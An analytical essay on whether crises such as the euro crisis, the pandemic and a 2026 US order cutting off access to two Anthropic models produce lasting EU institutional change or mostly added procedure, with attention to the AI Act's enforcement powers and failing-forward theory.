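# Do crises change how the EU governs AI, or only add procedure?

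## How EU rules on AI are made, and what would count as lasting change

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, an American AI company, to cut off every foreign national from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To comply, the company disabled both models for all its customers, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Washington lifted the order on 30 June (Global Trade Alert, *U.S. Administration suspends foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). The episode renewed an old question about whether crises change the European Union's powers and laws or mostly produce strategies, coordination groups and temporary measures.

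Whether a crisis changes how the EU governs AI depends partly on the EU's existing institutions and legal procedures, because it can respond only through them.

### Who decides

The EU's 27 member states have handed some of their law-making to common institutions. The European Commission, the EU's executive, drafts nearly all proposals for EU law and enforces much of the resulting law. Its proposals go to the Council of the EU, where ministers from the national governments sit, and to the European Parliament, which citizens elect every five years. The Council usually votes by qualified majority (at least 55% of the states, with at least 65% of the population), so on most subjects no single government can veto a proposal.

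The European Council, the summit of heads of state and government, is separate from the Council of the EU. It sets the EU's direction but passes no laws. In October 2020 the leaders asked the Commission for ways to raise investment in AI and for a clear definition of high-risk systems, according to the Council of the EU's *Artificial intelligence act*, an official guide to the law. Six months later the Commission proposed the AI Act.

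EU agencies, such as the cybersecurity agency ENISA, supply expertise and run common services, but most cannot give companies binding orders. The Court of Justice makes the final decision on what EU law means, and it can annul a measure that is based on the wrong treaty article. The choice of article matters in an emergency because it determines who gets a vote.

### The routes open after a shock

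By default, the EU makes laws through the ordinary legislative procedure, in which the Commission proposes a law and the Parliament and the Council must both agree to it. The AI Act took three years and three months, from the proposal in April 2021 to entry into force in August 2024, with the final deal reached after three days of talks in December 2023. The procedure can go faster. The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which amends the AI Act, on 19 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*, and the Council gave its final approval a little over seven months later, on 29 June 2026. But the Omnibus postponed duties that were about to start, which gave the institutions a reason to hurry, so it is probably a poor guide to how quickly the EU could pass a law that takes money or power from governments.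 The Commission can stop a bill by never proposing it, the Parliament can vote it down, and a large enough minority of governments can block it in the Council.

Article 122 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU is the emergency route, and it leaves the Parliament out. *Legal bases in Article 122 TFEU* (Mańko, 2025), a briefing for the Parliament's research service, traces it to the 1957 Treaty of Rome. Its first paragraph allows the Council, on a proposal from the Commission, to adopt measures "appropriate to the economic situation", in particular when there are severe difficulties in supplying certain products, such as energy. The second allows financial help for a state in difficulty because of natural disasters or exceptional events beyond its control. The wording does not exclude cloud computing or AI models, but whether the Court would accept them is an open question.

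Article 122 lets the Council act quickly. The Commission proposed SAFE, a loan scheme for national defence spending, under that article on 19 March 2025. The Council adopted it ten weeks later, on 27 May, according to a written question from Gomart, Bellamy and colleagues (2025), a group of members of the Parliament. In December 2025 the Council used Article 122 again, to freeze Russian assets indefinitely. Clingendael, the Dutch institute for international relations, stresses in *Managing Crises Sharing Power* (2026) that a qualified majority was enough, whereas EU sanctions normally need the consent of every government. Finabel (2026), a body through which European armies work on interoperability, lists financial, health, migration, energy and security crises among those that entrenched Article 122 as the Union's emergency clause.

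Lawyers disagree about whether measures under Article 122 can be permanent. The Council's legal service holds that measures under its first paragraph must be temporary, since permanent ones would encroach on the treaty articles that give the Parliament a vote. A study for the Parliament's constitutional affairs committee is more cautious about that limit, noting that the Council has already used the paragraph for two permanent frameworks, one for emergency support inside the Union and one for the supply of medical countermeasures. Mańko's briefing suggests reconciling the two positions by treating the frameworks as permanent but the powers in them as temporary, because the Council designed them for temporary situations. If that reading holds, Article 122 can create standing powers that are inactive between emergencies.

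The Parliament has few ways to resist. Under a joint declaration of December 2020, it can examine the budget effects of an Article 122 proposal. It can also sue. It did so over SAFE in August 2025 but asked the Court to keep the scheme running in the meantime, according to the European Parliament's *Security Action for Europe (SAFE)*. It can try to dismiss the whole Commission, which requires two-thirds of the votes cast. Four such motions failed between the 2024 elections and summer 2026, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Powers of the European Parliament*.

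When some governments refuse to agree to a change, the others can sign a treaty among themselves, outside EU law. During the euro crisis, in December 2011, Britain refused to change the EU treaties to tighten budget discipline, so 25 of the then 27 governments signed a separate treaty, the Fiscal Compact, in March 2012. It took effect in January 2013. No single state could block it, because it needed ratification by only twelve euro-area states. But such a treaty binds only its signatories, cannot override EU law and gives the European Parliament no vote.

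Changing the EU treaties is the slowest route and the easiest to block, because every government must agree and every state must ratify, in some cases by referendum. Coman, Crespy and Schmidt describe several failures and delays in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of their book on the EU after the Great Recession. The French Assembly stopped a European Defence Community in 1954. Danish voters rejected the Maastricht Treaty in 1992, with 50.7% against, and it came into force only after Denmark had negotiated exemptions. French and Dutch voters rejected a proposed EU constitution in 2005, less than a year after governments had signed it, and its replacement, the Lisbon Treaty, did not take effect until December 2009. The Parliament wants a treaty change that would replace Article 122 with an emergency clause under its own full scrutiny. It repeated its call for treaty reform in November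 2023, after the Council had left an earlier one unanswered.

Since 2008 the EU has mostly worked with the treaties it has. *EU Emergency*, an article in the *Columbia Journal of European Law*, goes further and finds that the EU ultimately responded to each crisis within those treaties, sometimes after governments had first tried to act alone. According to the article, joint banking supervision rested on the ordinary power to regulate the internal market. The AI Act rests largely on the same power, so a binding response to an AI shock needs no new treaty as long as it looks like market regulation. Military AI or national intelligence would be much harder to regulate that way.

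The last route is a non-binding measure, such as a strategy, a set of guidelines or a new expert group. The Commission can produce one in weeks, and no one has much reason to block it, since governments that dislike it can ignore it. In April 2021 the Commission issued a "coordinated plan" of joint actions with the member states alongside the AI Act proposal.

These differences in speed affect any judgment about what a crisis changed. A plan will nearly always come first, an Article 122 measure may follow within months, and ordinary legislation can take years. Six months after a shock, an observer will find mostly plans, even if legislation comes later.

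### What the AI Act already allows

The AI Act sorts uses of AI by risk. It bans some, including social scoring and emotion recognition at work. The Omnibus added a ban on apps that generate sexual images of people without their consent. Systems for high-risk uses, such as recruitment, lending or medical diagnosis, must meet strict requirements on testing, transparency and human supervision before they reach the market, though the Omnibus postponed these requirements. Chatbots and AI-generated content must be disclosed as such. The Act imposes no duties on spam filters or video games.

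The Act sets separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can be used for many different tasks. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, their providers must keep technical documentation, give information to the companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. A model has "systemic risk" if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this for any model trained with more than 10^25 floating point operations, a measure of computing work, and the Commission can also designate models below that threshold. Article 55 also requires providers of models with systemic risk to test them adversarially, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and intrusion.

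These duties began in August 2025, though models already on the market before then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission could not enforce the duties until 2 August 2026. Its AI Office, which is a department of the Commission and not an independent agency, can now enforce them. A case against a provider could run as follows.

The Commission starts by asking for documents and information under Article 91. If these do not settle whether the provider complies, or if there is a systemic risk to investigate, the AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92, with outside experts if it wishes. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, of July 2026, lets the Commission ask for the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work), its source code and the infrastructure that hosts it. The Commission may also ask for every level of access that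 the company's own staff have, and it can require the company to switch off any logging that would track the inspectors.

Under Article 93 the Commission can then request that the provider take safety measures, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that ignores a request faces a fine under Article 101 of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before fining a provider, the Commission must present its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply, and the Court can cancel, reduce or raise the fine. In urgent cases, if the Commission initially finds an infringement and there is a risk of serious damage, it can order interim measures that keep a model off the market before formal proceedings open.

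Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* ranks the Commission's powers over frontier AI among the most far-reaching any government has claimed. The Commission can use them to inspect a model, restrain it or remove it from Europe, but not to make a foreign company keep supplying one. In June 2026 they were still seven weeks from taking effect, and even in force they would have been little help against an order from Washington.

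### Shocks, junctures and a four-part test

Here, an external shock means a sudden event that the EU did not choose and that makes an existing policy look costly or inadequate. Its causes can be old. Coman and colleagues borrow the political scientist Paul Pierson's image of an earthquake, in which pressure builds slowly and the outcome comes quickly. The June 2026 order fits that image because Europe's reliance on American models had grown for years before anyone in Washington used it.

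A critical juncture is a rarer event, a short period in which choices are unusually open and the one made becomes hard to reverse. Coman and colleagues quote James Mahoney's definition, in which, once actors have picked an option, "it becomes progressively more difficult to return to the initial point". They follow the political scientist Sergio Fabbrini in counting only two junctures between the 1950s and the 2000s: the founding treaties of the 1950s and the Maastricht Treaty after the Cold War. Recent events are hard to judge by this definition, because nobody can tell whether a choice will be hard to reverse until someone has tried to reverse it.

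Added process, at the other end, means strategies, guidance, coordination groups, reporting and reviews that bind nobody and move no power or money. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, finds that the AI Act itself "remains very procedural", and much of it does consist of documenting, assessing and reporting. But a company that skips those steps can be fined, so they are binding duties with procedural content and don't count as added process.

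Between these extremes a more practical yardstick is possible. A response to a shock counts as lasting institutional change if it meets four conditions:

1. It creates new binding duties or powers.
2. A body exists that is able to use them.
3. Money or staff for the work outlast the emergency.
4. The duties or powers are still in use about five years later.

Five years is a convention, but it is useful because it is the length of a term of the Parliament and the Commission, so a measure that lasts that long has survived at least one European election. A dormant framework under Article 122 is a borderline case. It clearly creates a power, but it meets the last condition only if the Council has since activated it or an office has kept it funded and ready.

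The AI Act shows how the test works. It creates duties and powers, and it has a body, the AI Office, to use them. Money and staff are less certain. The AI Office was hiring as enforcement began, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*, and a panel of 60 independent experts had recently met for the first time. But national authorities enforce much of the Act, and the European Commission acknowledges in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) that success will also depend on member states giving them adequate resources. The enforcement powers will not be five years old until August 2031. No response to a recent AI shock can meet the durability condition yet, so a verdict now has to rest on the other three conditions and on how similar measures have lasted in older fields.

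The test also doesn't show what caused the change. A law that passes after a crisis may have already been drafted, in which case the crisis affected its timing at most. Crediting the crisis requires evidence that the proposal did not exist before, or that a government or institution that had blocked it dropped its opposition.

### How guidance can harden into law

Measures that fail the first condition can still matter, because soft measures sometimes turn into hard ones. In 2016 the EU dealt with online hate speech through a voluntary code of conduct. Since 2022, as Crum notes, it has done so through the Digital Services Act, which is binding. A newer case concerns children and chatbots. *Article 14 of the Proposed EU KIDS Act* (Zarkos, 2026) describes 2025 guidelines in which the Commission recommended that platforms open to minors not switch on AI features automatically, make them easy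 to turn off and warn users that they are talking to a machine. On 17 September 2026 the Commission proposed a law that would place specific duties on AI companions and general chatbots that minors can use. It is still only a proposal, and the guidelines elaborated a binding, if vague, duty in the Digital Services Act, so they already had some basis in hard law.

Guidance can also affect companies before any new law is passed. The Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models are not legally binding, but the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on them, so companies have good reason to follow them. Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the Commission must consider commitments made under a code of practice when it sets a fine. Under Article 93, it can issue a decision that makes a provider's voluntary commitment to reduce a systemic risk binding.

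A soft measure followed by a hard one does not prove that the first led to the second. The strongest evidence would be a law that repeats the content of earlier guidance and whose drafters give poor compliance with that guidance as their reason for legislating. It would also help to find that the law relied on data or staff from an earlier working group or reporting scheme. Evidence that soft measures do not lead to hard ones would include governments citing a voluntary code as grounds for not legislating, or a strategy leading, after a review, to another strategy.

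## The view that crises build lasting EU institutions

Some scholars see a pattern throughout the EU's history in which weak measures adopted under pressure later develop into strong ones. Guidance that becomes law is a small example. The best-known statement of this idea comes from Jean Monnet, the French official who planned the coal and steel community of the 1950s, which grew into the EU. Monnet wrote in a memoir that "Europe will be forged in crises" and would be the sum of the solutions adopted for them.

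Jones, Kelemen and Meunier (2021), who have done most to develop the idea, reject it in that form. In *Failing forward?*, they quote Monnet but say they are not making his argument, because some crises lead nowhere and some integration happens without any crisis. They make the narrower claim that the EU often deepens through a cycle of weak compromise, failure and repair. Their account relies on the older idea of spillover.

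### Spillover

Spillover is pressure for more integration in one field that comes from integration in another. Ernst Haas, an American political scientist, set out the idea in 1958 in a study of the European Coal and Steel Community. A common market in coal works poorly if national railways charge more to carry foreign coal than domestic coal, so governments that share a coal market soon have to agree on railway rates too.

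Haas and later writers in this tradition, called neofunctionalists, describe three forms of such pressure. Niemann and Ioannou (2015) apply them to the euro crisis in *European economic integration in times of crisis*. Functional spillover comes from links between policies, as with coal and railways. Political spillover happens when business associations, trade unions or national politicians conclude that they cannot solve a problem at home and press for a European solution. Cultivated spillover comes from the EU's own institutions, which gain powers when integration advances and so have a reason to draft ambitious proposals and broker deals.

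Niemann and Ioannou expect functional pressure to produce reform under four conditions: governments care a great deal about the original goal, that goal depends on action in a neighbouring field, no acceptable alternative exists, and leading politicians believe that the other three conditions hold. Because politicians must be convinced, pressure can build for years without effect. A crisis can convince a minister that a design flaw economists have criticised for a decade must be fixed within days.

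President Charles de Gaulle of France paralysed the Community in the 1960s, and in the mid-1970s Haas declared neofunctionalism "obsolete" (Niemann and Schmitter, 2009). The theory returned in the mid-1980s, when integration picked up again. Because its standing rose and fell with the pace of integration, it may only describe the trend rather than explain it. The same doubt applies to failing forward.

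### The failing-forward cycle

Jones, Kelemen and Meunier (2016) developed the theory from the euro crisis in *Failing Forward?*, an earlier article with the same main title. The cycle starts with a bargain between governments that want to act together but disagree about how much power to hand over. Because the reluctant governments can refuse, the deal settles at the most they will accept, which the theory calls the "lowest common denominator". The resulting institution lacks something it needs.

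For a while the incomplete institution works, though not as well as a complete one would. Then a shock hits that the missing part would have prevented or contained, and it threatens everything the governments have built. Dismantling the arrangement usually looks worse to them than deepening it, so they deepen it. But they still disagree about how much power to share, so they add only what they think it needs to survive. The institution is then stronger but still incomplete, and the remaining gap can cause the next crisis.

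The shock itself can come from outside. The shock to the euro came from American subprime mortgages, but Jones and colleagues describe the failures that followed as homegrown.

The theory combines two schools that usually compete. Intergovernmentalists explain integration by bargaining between governments that pursue their own interests, which fits crisis summits. Neofunctionalists explain it by spillover, which fits the change over ten or twenty years. Jones and colleagues think each school is right about its own time scale. They were puzzled that leaders in the euro crisis kept adopting stopgaps that many of them knew would not hold.

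The 2021 article also gives three conditions for when to expect the cycle. First, the crisis has to be big, meaning that it affects many countries, does not fit familiar ways of thinking and seems to threaten the survival of the arrangement. Second, the EU needs to have some power in the field already, but not exclusive power. Where it has none, the Commission has little standing to push for more, and where its power is exclusive, governments have little left to transfer. Third, going back has to be costly. The article compares the governments to a driver stuck in the middle of an intersection, for whom the quickest way out of danger may be forward.

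AI regulation meets the second of these conditions fairly well, because the Commission and national authorities share the enforcement of the AI Act. It does less well on how hard it is to retreat. The Digital Omnibus postponed the Act's high-risk duties within eight months, whereas no government has found an easy way to leave the euro.

### Rescue funds for the euro

When governments agreed on the euro at Maastricht, they gave monetary policy to the European Central Bank (ECB) and kept budgets and bank supervision largely in national hands. The treaty also barred them from taking on one another's debts. Niemann and Ioannou trace the crisis to the mismatches in this design. A government that borrowed too much could harm the whole currency area, yet it no longer had a currency of its own to devalue. Banks operated across borders under supervisors who mostly looked inward. And the two problems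 fed each other, because banks held large amounts of their own governments' debt while governments had to rescue their own banks. After the American bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in 2008, the Irish government had to offer to underwrite the country's entire banking system, as the same three political scientists recall in a shorter account, Good Authority's *Is Europe failing, or is it 'failing forward'?*

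In spring 2010 Greece could no longer borrow affordably on the bond markets, and in early May the other euro governments agreed to lend it money directly. Investors doubted that this would be enough. At an emergency EU summit on Friday 7 May, the president of Cyprus asked for a few days to consider a larger rescue fund. German Chancellor Angela Merkel refused because a decision had to come before the markets reopened. Finance ministers agreed on the fund late that Sunday night.

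EU governments set up two funds. The European Financial Stabilisation Mechanism let the Commission borrow up to €60 billion against the EU budget. The larger European Financial Stability Facility (EFSF), intended to be temporary, could lend €440 billion against guarantees from the euro states. According to Banque de France's *European Financial Stabilisation Mechanism (EFSM)*, the EFSF helped Ireland, Portugal and Greece, has made no new loans since July 2013 and will exist only until borrowers repay its existing loans.

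The temporary fund led quickly to a permanent one. In March 2011 governments agreed on the European Stability Mechanism (ESM), which opened in October 2012 with its own treaty and a lending capacity of €500 billion. They also added a paragraph to Article 136 of the EU treaty to give it a legal footing. According to its annual report (ESM 2026), the ESM has €709.4 billion in capital, of which members have paid in €81.1 billion and can be called on for the rest. The ESM and the EFSF together lent €295 billion to Ireland, Portugal, Greece, Spain and Cyprus between 2010 and 2018.

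The ESM passes the four-part test for lasting institutional change. Its members have a binding duty to supply capital, it has its own staff and money in Luxembourg, and it was still lending to Greece more than five years after it opened. It has made no rescue loans since 2018 and could be called dormant, but it is still funded and markets take it into account. A more serious reservation is that it stands outside EU law. Its powers rest on a treaty between the euro states, and any of them can block a change to that treaty by declining to ratify it.

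### Stricter budget rules

The euro's founders had tried to limit deficits with the Stability and Growth Pact, which caps annual deficits at 3% of GDP and public debt at 60%. Governments were already disregarding its rules by 2003. During the crisis the EU strengthened them several times within three years. The "six-pack", six laws of late 2011, made penalties harder to block. A fine that the Commission recommends against a euro state for breaking the deficit rules takes effect unless a qualified majority of governments votes it down. The "two-pack" of 2013 required euro governments to send their draft budgets to the Commission each autumn, before national parliaments adopt them. The Fiscal Compact required most of its signatories to write a balanced-budget rule into national law.

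Niemann and Ioannou's account of the six-pack shows how EU institutions can expand the opportunity for reform that a crisis creates. The Parliament had an equal vote on only four of the six laws but insisted on negotiating all six as one package, which kept the governments from weakening the Commission's role. There is weaker evidence that pressure from business mattered. BusinessEurope, the main European employers' lobby, had called for stricter and more automatic sanctions before the Commission did, and later said it was pleased with how many of its recommendations the laws contained. But Niemann and Ioannou found no proof that the Commission acted because of the lobbying, and officials watching the same bond markets could have reached the same conclusions on their own.

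The rules are still in use in 2026. According to Euractiv's *Italien bleibt in der Haushaltszwangsjacke der EU gefangen*, revised figures in September put Italy's 2025 deficit at 3.1% of GDP. That was a tenth of a point over the limit, enough to keep the country under the additional surveillance that Brussels applies to excessive deficits. So the budget reforms meet all four conditions. But the penalties have been less effective as a threat, and have lasted less well than the duty to submit to surveillance. In 2016 the Council found that Spain and Portugal had not done enough to cut their deficits, then set both fines at zero. The EU suspended the deficit limits from 2020 to 2023 because of the pandemic and rewrote much of the system in 2024.

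### The central bank and the banking union

The ECB changed mostly by using old powers in new ways. In December 2011 it began offering banks unusually long loans. The loans seemed to calm the market for Spanish and Italian government debt, but Jones and colleagues (2021) argue that they also tied banks more closely to their governments and so contributed to another crisis the following summer. In July 2012 Mario Draghi, the ECB's president, promised to do "whatever it takes" to preserve the euro. In September the ECB announced that it could buy the bonds of a government under market pressure without a fixed limit, provided that the government had accepted the conditions of an ESM programme. The pressure fell, and the ECB never had to buy any bonds under the scheme.

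This may have been the most effective single step of the crisis. The ECB reinterpreted its mandate without any law giving it a new power, and the Court of Justice accepted the interpretation in 2015. The scheme therefore formally fails the first condition, but it changed what governments and investors could expect from the bank, and the bank built on it with another bond-buying instrument in 2022. A test based on new legal powers will miss some changes in which an existing body finds that it can do more than people had assumed.

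Bank supervision went from coordination among national supervisors to an agreement on ECB supervision in about five years. Before the crisis, national supervisors coordinated through European committees, a typical form of added procedure. In 2009 the EU began turning the committees into authorities with more autonomy, which started work in 2011, and it set up a new board to watch for risks to the whole financial system. National supervisors kept control of individual banks. *European Financial Governance after the Global Crisis* (Kollárik, 2026) treats this as incomplete spillover, because banks still operated in an integrated market under fragmented control. By June 2012, the fear that weak banks would bankrupt the Spanish state, and that weak states would bankrupt their banks, threatened the euro. Euro-area leaders then agreed to put supervision under the ECB.

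The ECB took up that task in November 2014. It directly supervises the largest banks in the euro area and oversees national authorities' supervision of most of the small ones. It can fine a bank, require it to hold more capital or withdraw its licence. Joint supervision meets all four conditions more clearly than any other reform of the period, and there is a good case that the crisis caused it. Niemann and Ioannou note that officials had argued since the late 1980s for linking a common currency to common economic policies, but the argument had little influence on politicians until the markets turned. According to Good Authority, national governments resisted partly because they liked having banks that would lend cheaply to favoured industries and regions.

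Joint supervision also missed one of its original aims. Leaders wanted it partly so that the ESM could put capital directly into failing banks and spare their governments the cost. Jones and colleagues (2021) point out that the ESM never did so, and that the option was no longer available when Cypriot banks got into trouble in 2013.

Joint resolution, the orderly closing or selling of failing banks, is a more mixed result. The Single Resolution Board, an EU agency, has had full powers since January 2016. In June 2017 it imposed losses on the shareholders and some creditors of Banco Popular, a large Spanish bank, and sold the bank to a competitor for one euro within hours. The Commission and the Council also have a say in the board's decisions, which Kollárik reads as a compromise between efficiency and national control. The board can draw on a fund of about €80 billion that banks have paid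 for.

The fund has no public lender behind it for a crisis in which several large banks fail at once. Euro governments agreed in 2020 that the ESM should be that lender, with loans of up to €68 billion according to FIRSTonline, an Italian business news site. They signed the ESM treaty changes in early 2021, with a start date of January 2022 (Eunews, 2026). Nineteen members have ratified them, but the Italian parliament voted against on 21 December 2023. On 9 November 2026 Italy was still the only member that had not ratified and gave no sign that it would, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Mes*. In *Beyond the deadlock*, Arnal (2026) finds it odd that a country that traditionally favours sharing risks is blocking the changes, and judges that this weakens the EU's capacity to manage crises. Joint resolution therefore has the powers, the body and a record of use, but its money may not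 be enough in the kind of crisis governments designed it for.

The deposit insurance scheme never met even the first condition. Each country guarantees deposits of up to €100,000 through its own scheme, so savers in a country with weak finances may doubt the guarantee and move their money abroad, which makes the crisis worse. In November 2015 the Commission proposed a common European scheme that would gradually take over the risk. Germany opposed it because it did not want its banks to pay for failures elsewhere. In June 2026 Kollárik still counted the scheme as missing and concluded that spillover is "conditional rather than automatic". Bonini (2026) reports in *Pierrakakis vuole l'Unione bancaria (che passa per il MES)* that in September 2026 Kyriakos Pierrakakis, the Greek president of the Eurogroup, the regular meeting of euro-area finance ministers, again called completing the banking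 union crucial for growth.

The euro crisis therefore has a strong but uneven record of building institutions, and it did severe economic damage. Copelovitch, Frieden and Walter note that economic activity in the euro area was still below its pre-crisis level in 2016, nine years after the financial crisis began, and that the damage had outlasted that of the Great Depression. Jones, Kelemen and Meunier regard the cycle of failure and repair as dangerous because repeated failure makes leaders look incompetent and can wear away the public support that the next repair will need. So far the danger has been smaller than they feared. Schimmelfennig's *European integration in the Euro crisis* (2014) found that the crisis deepened integration despite hardship, political turmoil and a loss of popular support, and the 2021 article acknowledges that support for the EU later recovered.

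### The pandemic

Covid-19 reached Europe when the EU had few powers over health, which the treaties leave mainly to the member states. In March 2020 several governments restricted exports of masks and other medical supplies, even to each other. The EU responded with both financial and medical measures.

The first large sum came through SURE, a scheme of cheap loans that helped governments pay the wages of workers whose hours employers had cut. The Council adopted it under Article 122 in May 2020, with a ceiling of €100 billion. The Commission borrowed about €98 billion on the markets and lent it to 19 countries. Jones and colleagues (2021) see SURE as a good example of how an existing power helps the Commission in a crisis, since its modest record as a borrower supported its claim to issue the much larger debt that followed. SURE stopped lending at the end of 2022, and governments are still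 repaying the loans. SURE meets the first two conditions and fails the others, as its designers intended.

In July 2020, after more than four days of talks, EU leaders agreed to create NextGenerationEU, for which the Commission would borrow up to €750 billion in 2018 prices, €390 billion of it for grants and €360 billion for loans. Earlier crisis lending had left each country to repay its own rescue, but the EU as a whole would repay these grants, so richer states in effect helped to pay for poorer ones. An Article 122 regulation created the recovery instrument, an ordinary law set the terms for most of the spending, and a decision on the EU's revenue, which every member state had to ratify, permitted the borrowing. The last ratifications came in May 2021.

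Governments received most of the money in instalments, each paid after the Commission had checked that they had carried out agreed reforms and investments. This temporarily gave the Commission an influence over national policy that it had never had outside the rescue programmes. Countries had until 31 August 2026 to reach their last targets, and the Commission has until 31 December to make the last payments. The debt will remain much longer, with the final repayment due by 2058. In its proposal for the 2028–2034 EU budget, the Commission set aside about €24 billion a year for repayment and interest.

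NextGenerationEU clearly creates binding powers and has a capable body to use them, as the test requires. But those powers are hard to call lasting, because they end when their founders planned. From January 2027 the Commission can no longer pay out recovery money or borrow for new recovery spending, leaving only the debt and the staff who manage it. NextGenerationEU was still in use five years after it began, so it would also pass a strict reading of the test's last condition, but that result would be misleading.

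Governments already had a permanent alternative in the ESM. In 2020 it opened a credit line for pandemic health costs with almost no conditions, but member states refused to use it, according to FIRSTonline. Memories of the austerity that came with earlier ESM loans probably played a part. The failing-forward theory doesn't explain this well, since it implies that governments would strengthen the incomplete institution they already had.

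Before 2020, the EU had almost no system for buying vaccines jointly, only a voluntary arrangement from 2014 that let countries buy medical supplies together. In June 2020 the governments asked the Commission to negotiate with vaccine makers for all 27 of them, and it paid part of the price in advance from an emergency fund based on Article 122. Deliveries were slow at first, and early in 2021 the EU fell well behind Britain and the United States. But by the end of August 2021, 70% of adults in the EU had completed a first course of vaccination.

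The arrangement has partly lasted beyond the emergency. A law on serious cross-border health threats, adopted in late 2022 through the ordinary legislative procedure, gives joint purchasing a firmer basis and allows the Commission to declare a public health emergency for the whole EU. In June 2024 the Commission used joint purchasing to secure bird flu vaccine for 15 countries. But taking part is voluntary, so the law lets the EU offer joint purchasing but gives it little power to make countries join.

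The Commission created the Health Emergency Preparedness and Response Authority (HERA) in September 2021 as one of its own departments, by a decision that needed no vote in the Parliament. HERA tracks health threats, pays for research and manufacturing capacity, and buys and stockpiles medicines. The Commission gave it about €6 billion for the period up to 2027, mostly from existing programmes. Its strongest powers come from the Article 122 framework for medical countermeasures. Under that framework, the Commission can buy on behalf of governments and require companies to report on their stocks and production, but only once the Council has declared an emergency and activated these powers.

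By its fifth anniversary in September 2026, HERA had a staff, a budget and a record of purchases, which is more than most crisis bodies have. But its everyday work creates no binding obligations, and its funding after 2027 depends on the next EU budget. HERA meets the second condition and only partly meets the others. It shows how a crisis can leave behind an office whose emergency powers can be used only in another crisis.

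### Can the theory be wrong?

Critics can object that failing forward explains too much, because it takes an institution's growth as a sign that the cycle has worked and a lack of growth as a sign that the institution is incomplete and the next crisis will complete it. The 2021 article is open to this objection because it defines "forward" broadly. The definition covers new powers for the EU and closer coordination of national policies, but also the admission of new members and closer ties even with neighbours the EU does not intend to admit. By that standard, almost any response to a crisis, including a coordination group, could count as progress.

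Jones, Kelemen and Meunier reply that they do not expect every bargain to deepen integration, and that the transfer of authority is the most important measure of forward movement. They also report cases that went the other way. In the same collection, Emmons and Pavone argue that the EU "failed to fail forward" when the governments of Hungary and Poland undermined the courts, because officials and governments that opposed intervention found persuasive reasons to do nothing. Conant, another contributor, shows how court rulings that extended EU citizenship rights fed the backlash that led to Brexit. In *European Integration (Theory) in Times of Crisis*, Schimmelfennig found that the crisis over border controls inside the Schengen area had similar causes to the euro crisis but did not deepen integration to a comparable degree.

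These cases show that the theory has limits, which is some progress, but it still gives no date by which its predictions should come true. In 2016 its three proponents suggested in Good Authority that with each new crisis leaders could take another halting step towards a complete banking union. Since then Europe has had a pandemic, an energy shock and, in 2023, the collapse of Credit Suisse in neighbouring Switzerland. The deposit scheme is no closer and the lender for the resolution fund remains blocked. Unless the theory specifies in advance which kind of crisis should lead to further integration, a defender can always say that none of these was the right kind, and nobody can show otherwise.

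The euro crisis cannot serve as a test either, because the theory was built to fit it. Nicoli (2019), in *Neofunctionalism revisited*, took a more systematic approach to a related theory, comparing its expectations with legal documents and a survey of experts for most episodes of crisis-led integration from 2011 to 2016. Because the sample includes only episodes in which integration happened, it can show how integration happened but not how often a crisis produces no integration.

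The pandemic is a better test because it came after the theory, but scholars disagree about the result. Rhodes compares the EU's early handling of the pandemic as a whole with that of the United States and argues that governments went well beyond the lowest common denominator. Howarth and Quaglia look only at the fiscal response and think that governments again settled for something too small and not aimed at the euro's particular weaknesses. Donnelly shares their pessimism and regards the incremental approach as deliberate, because the strongest states insist on their own terms. Part of the disagreement comes from what each chose to measure. The four-part test reduces that vagueness because it fixes in advance what counts as change and allows about five years for it to happen. By that test, the theory does well on bank supervision and the ESM but badly on deposit insurance.

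### Temporary by design

The other objection concerns the pandemic money. SURE and NextGenerationEU had end dates from the start, and several governments, including the Netherlands and Austria, agreed to the recovery fund on the understanding that it would happen only once. On this reading, the EU made a large one-off payment, with the end date as a condition of agreement, rather than taking a weak first step towards a common budget for crises.

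Supporters of the theory can answer that the EFSF was temporary too, and that it had a permanent successor, the ESM, within two and a half years. But governments agreed on the ESM in March 2011, when the crisis was still getting worse and each delay was raising borrowing costs in the bond markets. They have faced no comparable pressure to replace NextGenerationEU, and in the six years since they created it they have not agreed on a permanent fund of its kind.

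EU governments have, however, continued to borrow together. The SAFE defence scheme offers up to €150 billion in loans. In December 2025 EU leaders agreed to borrow another €90 billion to support Ukraine. In July 2025 the Commission proposed a standing facility for the 2028–2034 budget that could lend governments up to about €400 billion in a future crisis. If the Council adopted it, that would be the strongest evidence yet for the view that temporary measures become permanent.

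So far, the practice of common borrowing has outlasted any particular scheme, and each use of it needs a new decision. The newer schemes are also more cautious than the recovery fund in one respect, as SAFE offers governments loans but no grants. These loans depend on governments being willing to borrow, and in July 2026 the EU was losing patience with Italy, which had still not decided whether to take a €14.9 billion defence loan, according to Euronews' *EU grows impatient over Italy's hesitancy on €14.9bn defence loan* (2026).

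## The view that crises mostly add procedure and temporary measures

The EU's repeated one-off borrowing also supports a more sceptical view, that crises mostly add procedure and temporary measures. Research on mass politics, crisis routines and emergency rule gives reasons to expect this, and the 2015 migration crisis is the case that best supports it. In *The EU and the Creative and Destructive Impact of Crises*, a review of the crises since 2009 for the think tank Carnegie Europe, Lehne (2022) treats the migration crisis as the counterexample to the belief that the EU always comes out of a crisis stronger.

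### National identity as a brake

The political scientists Liesbet Hooghe and Gary Marks first set out their theory of postfunctionalism in *A Postfunctionalist Theory of European Integration* (2009). For decades most voters left the EU to their leaders, which Hooghe and Marks call a "permissive consensus". That changed when parties began to fight elections and referendums over Europe. Since then, according to the theory, the preferences of voters and national parties have decided how much power the EU gets, and national identity does much to shape those preferences.

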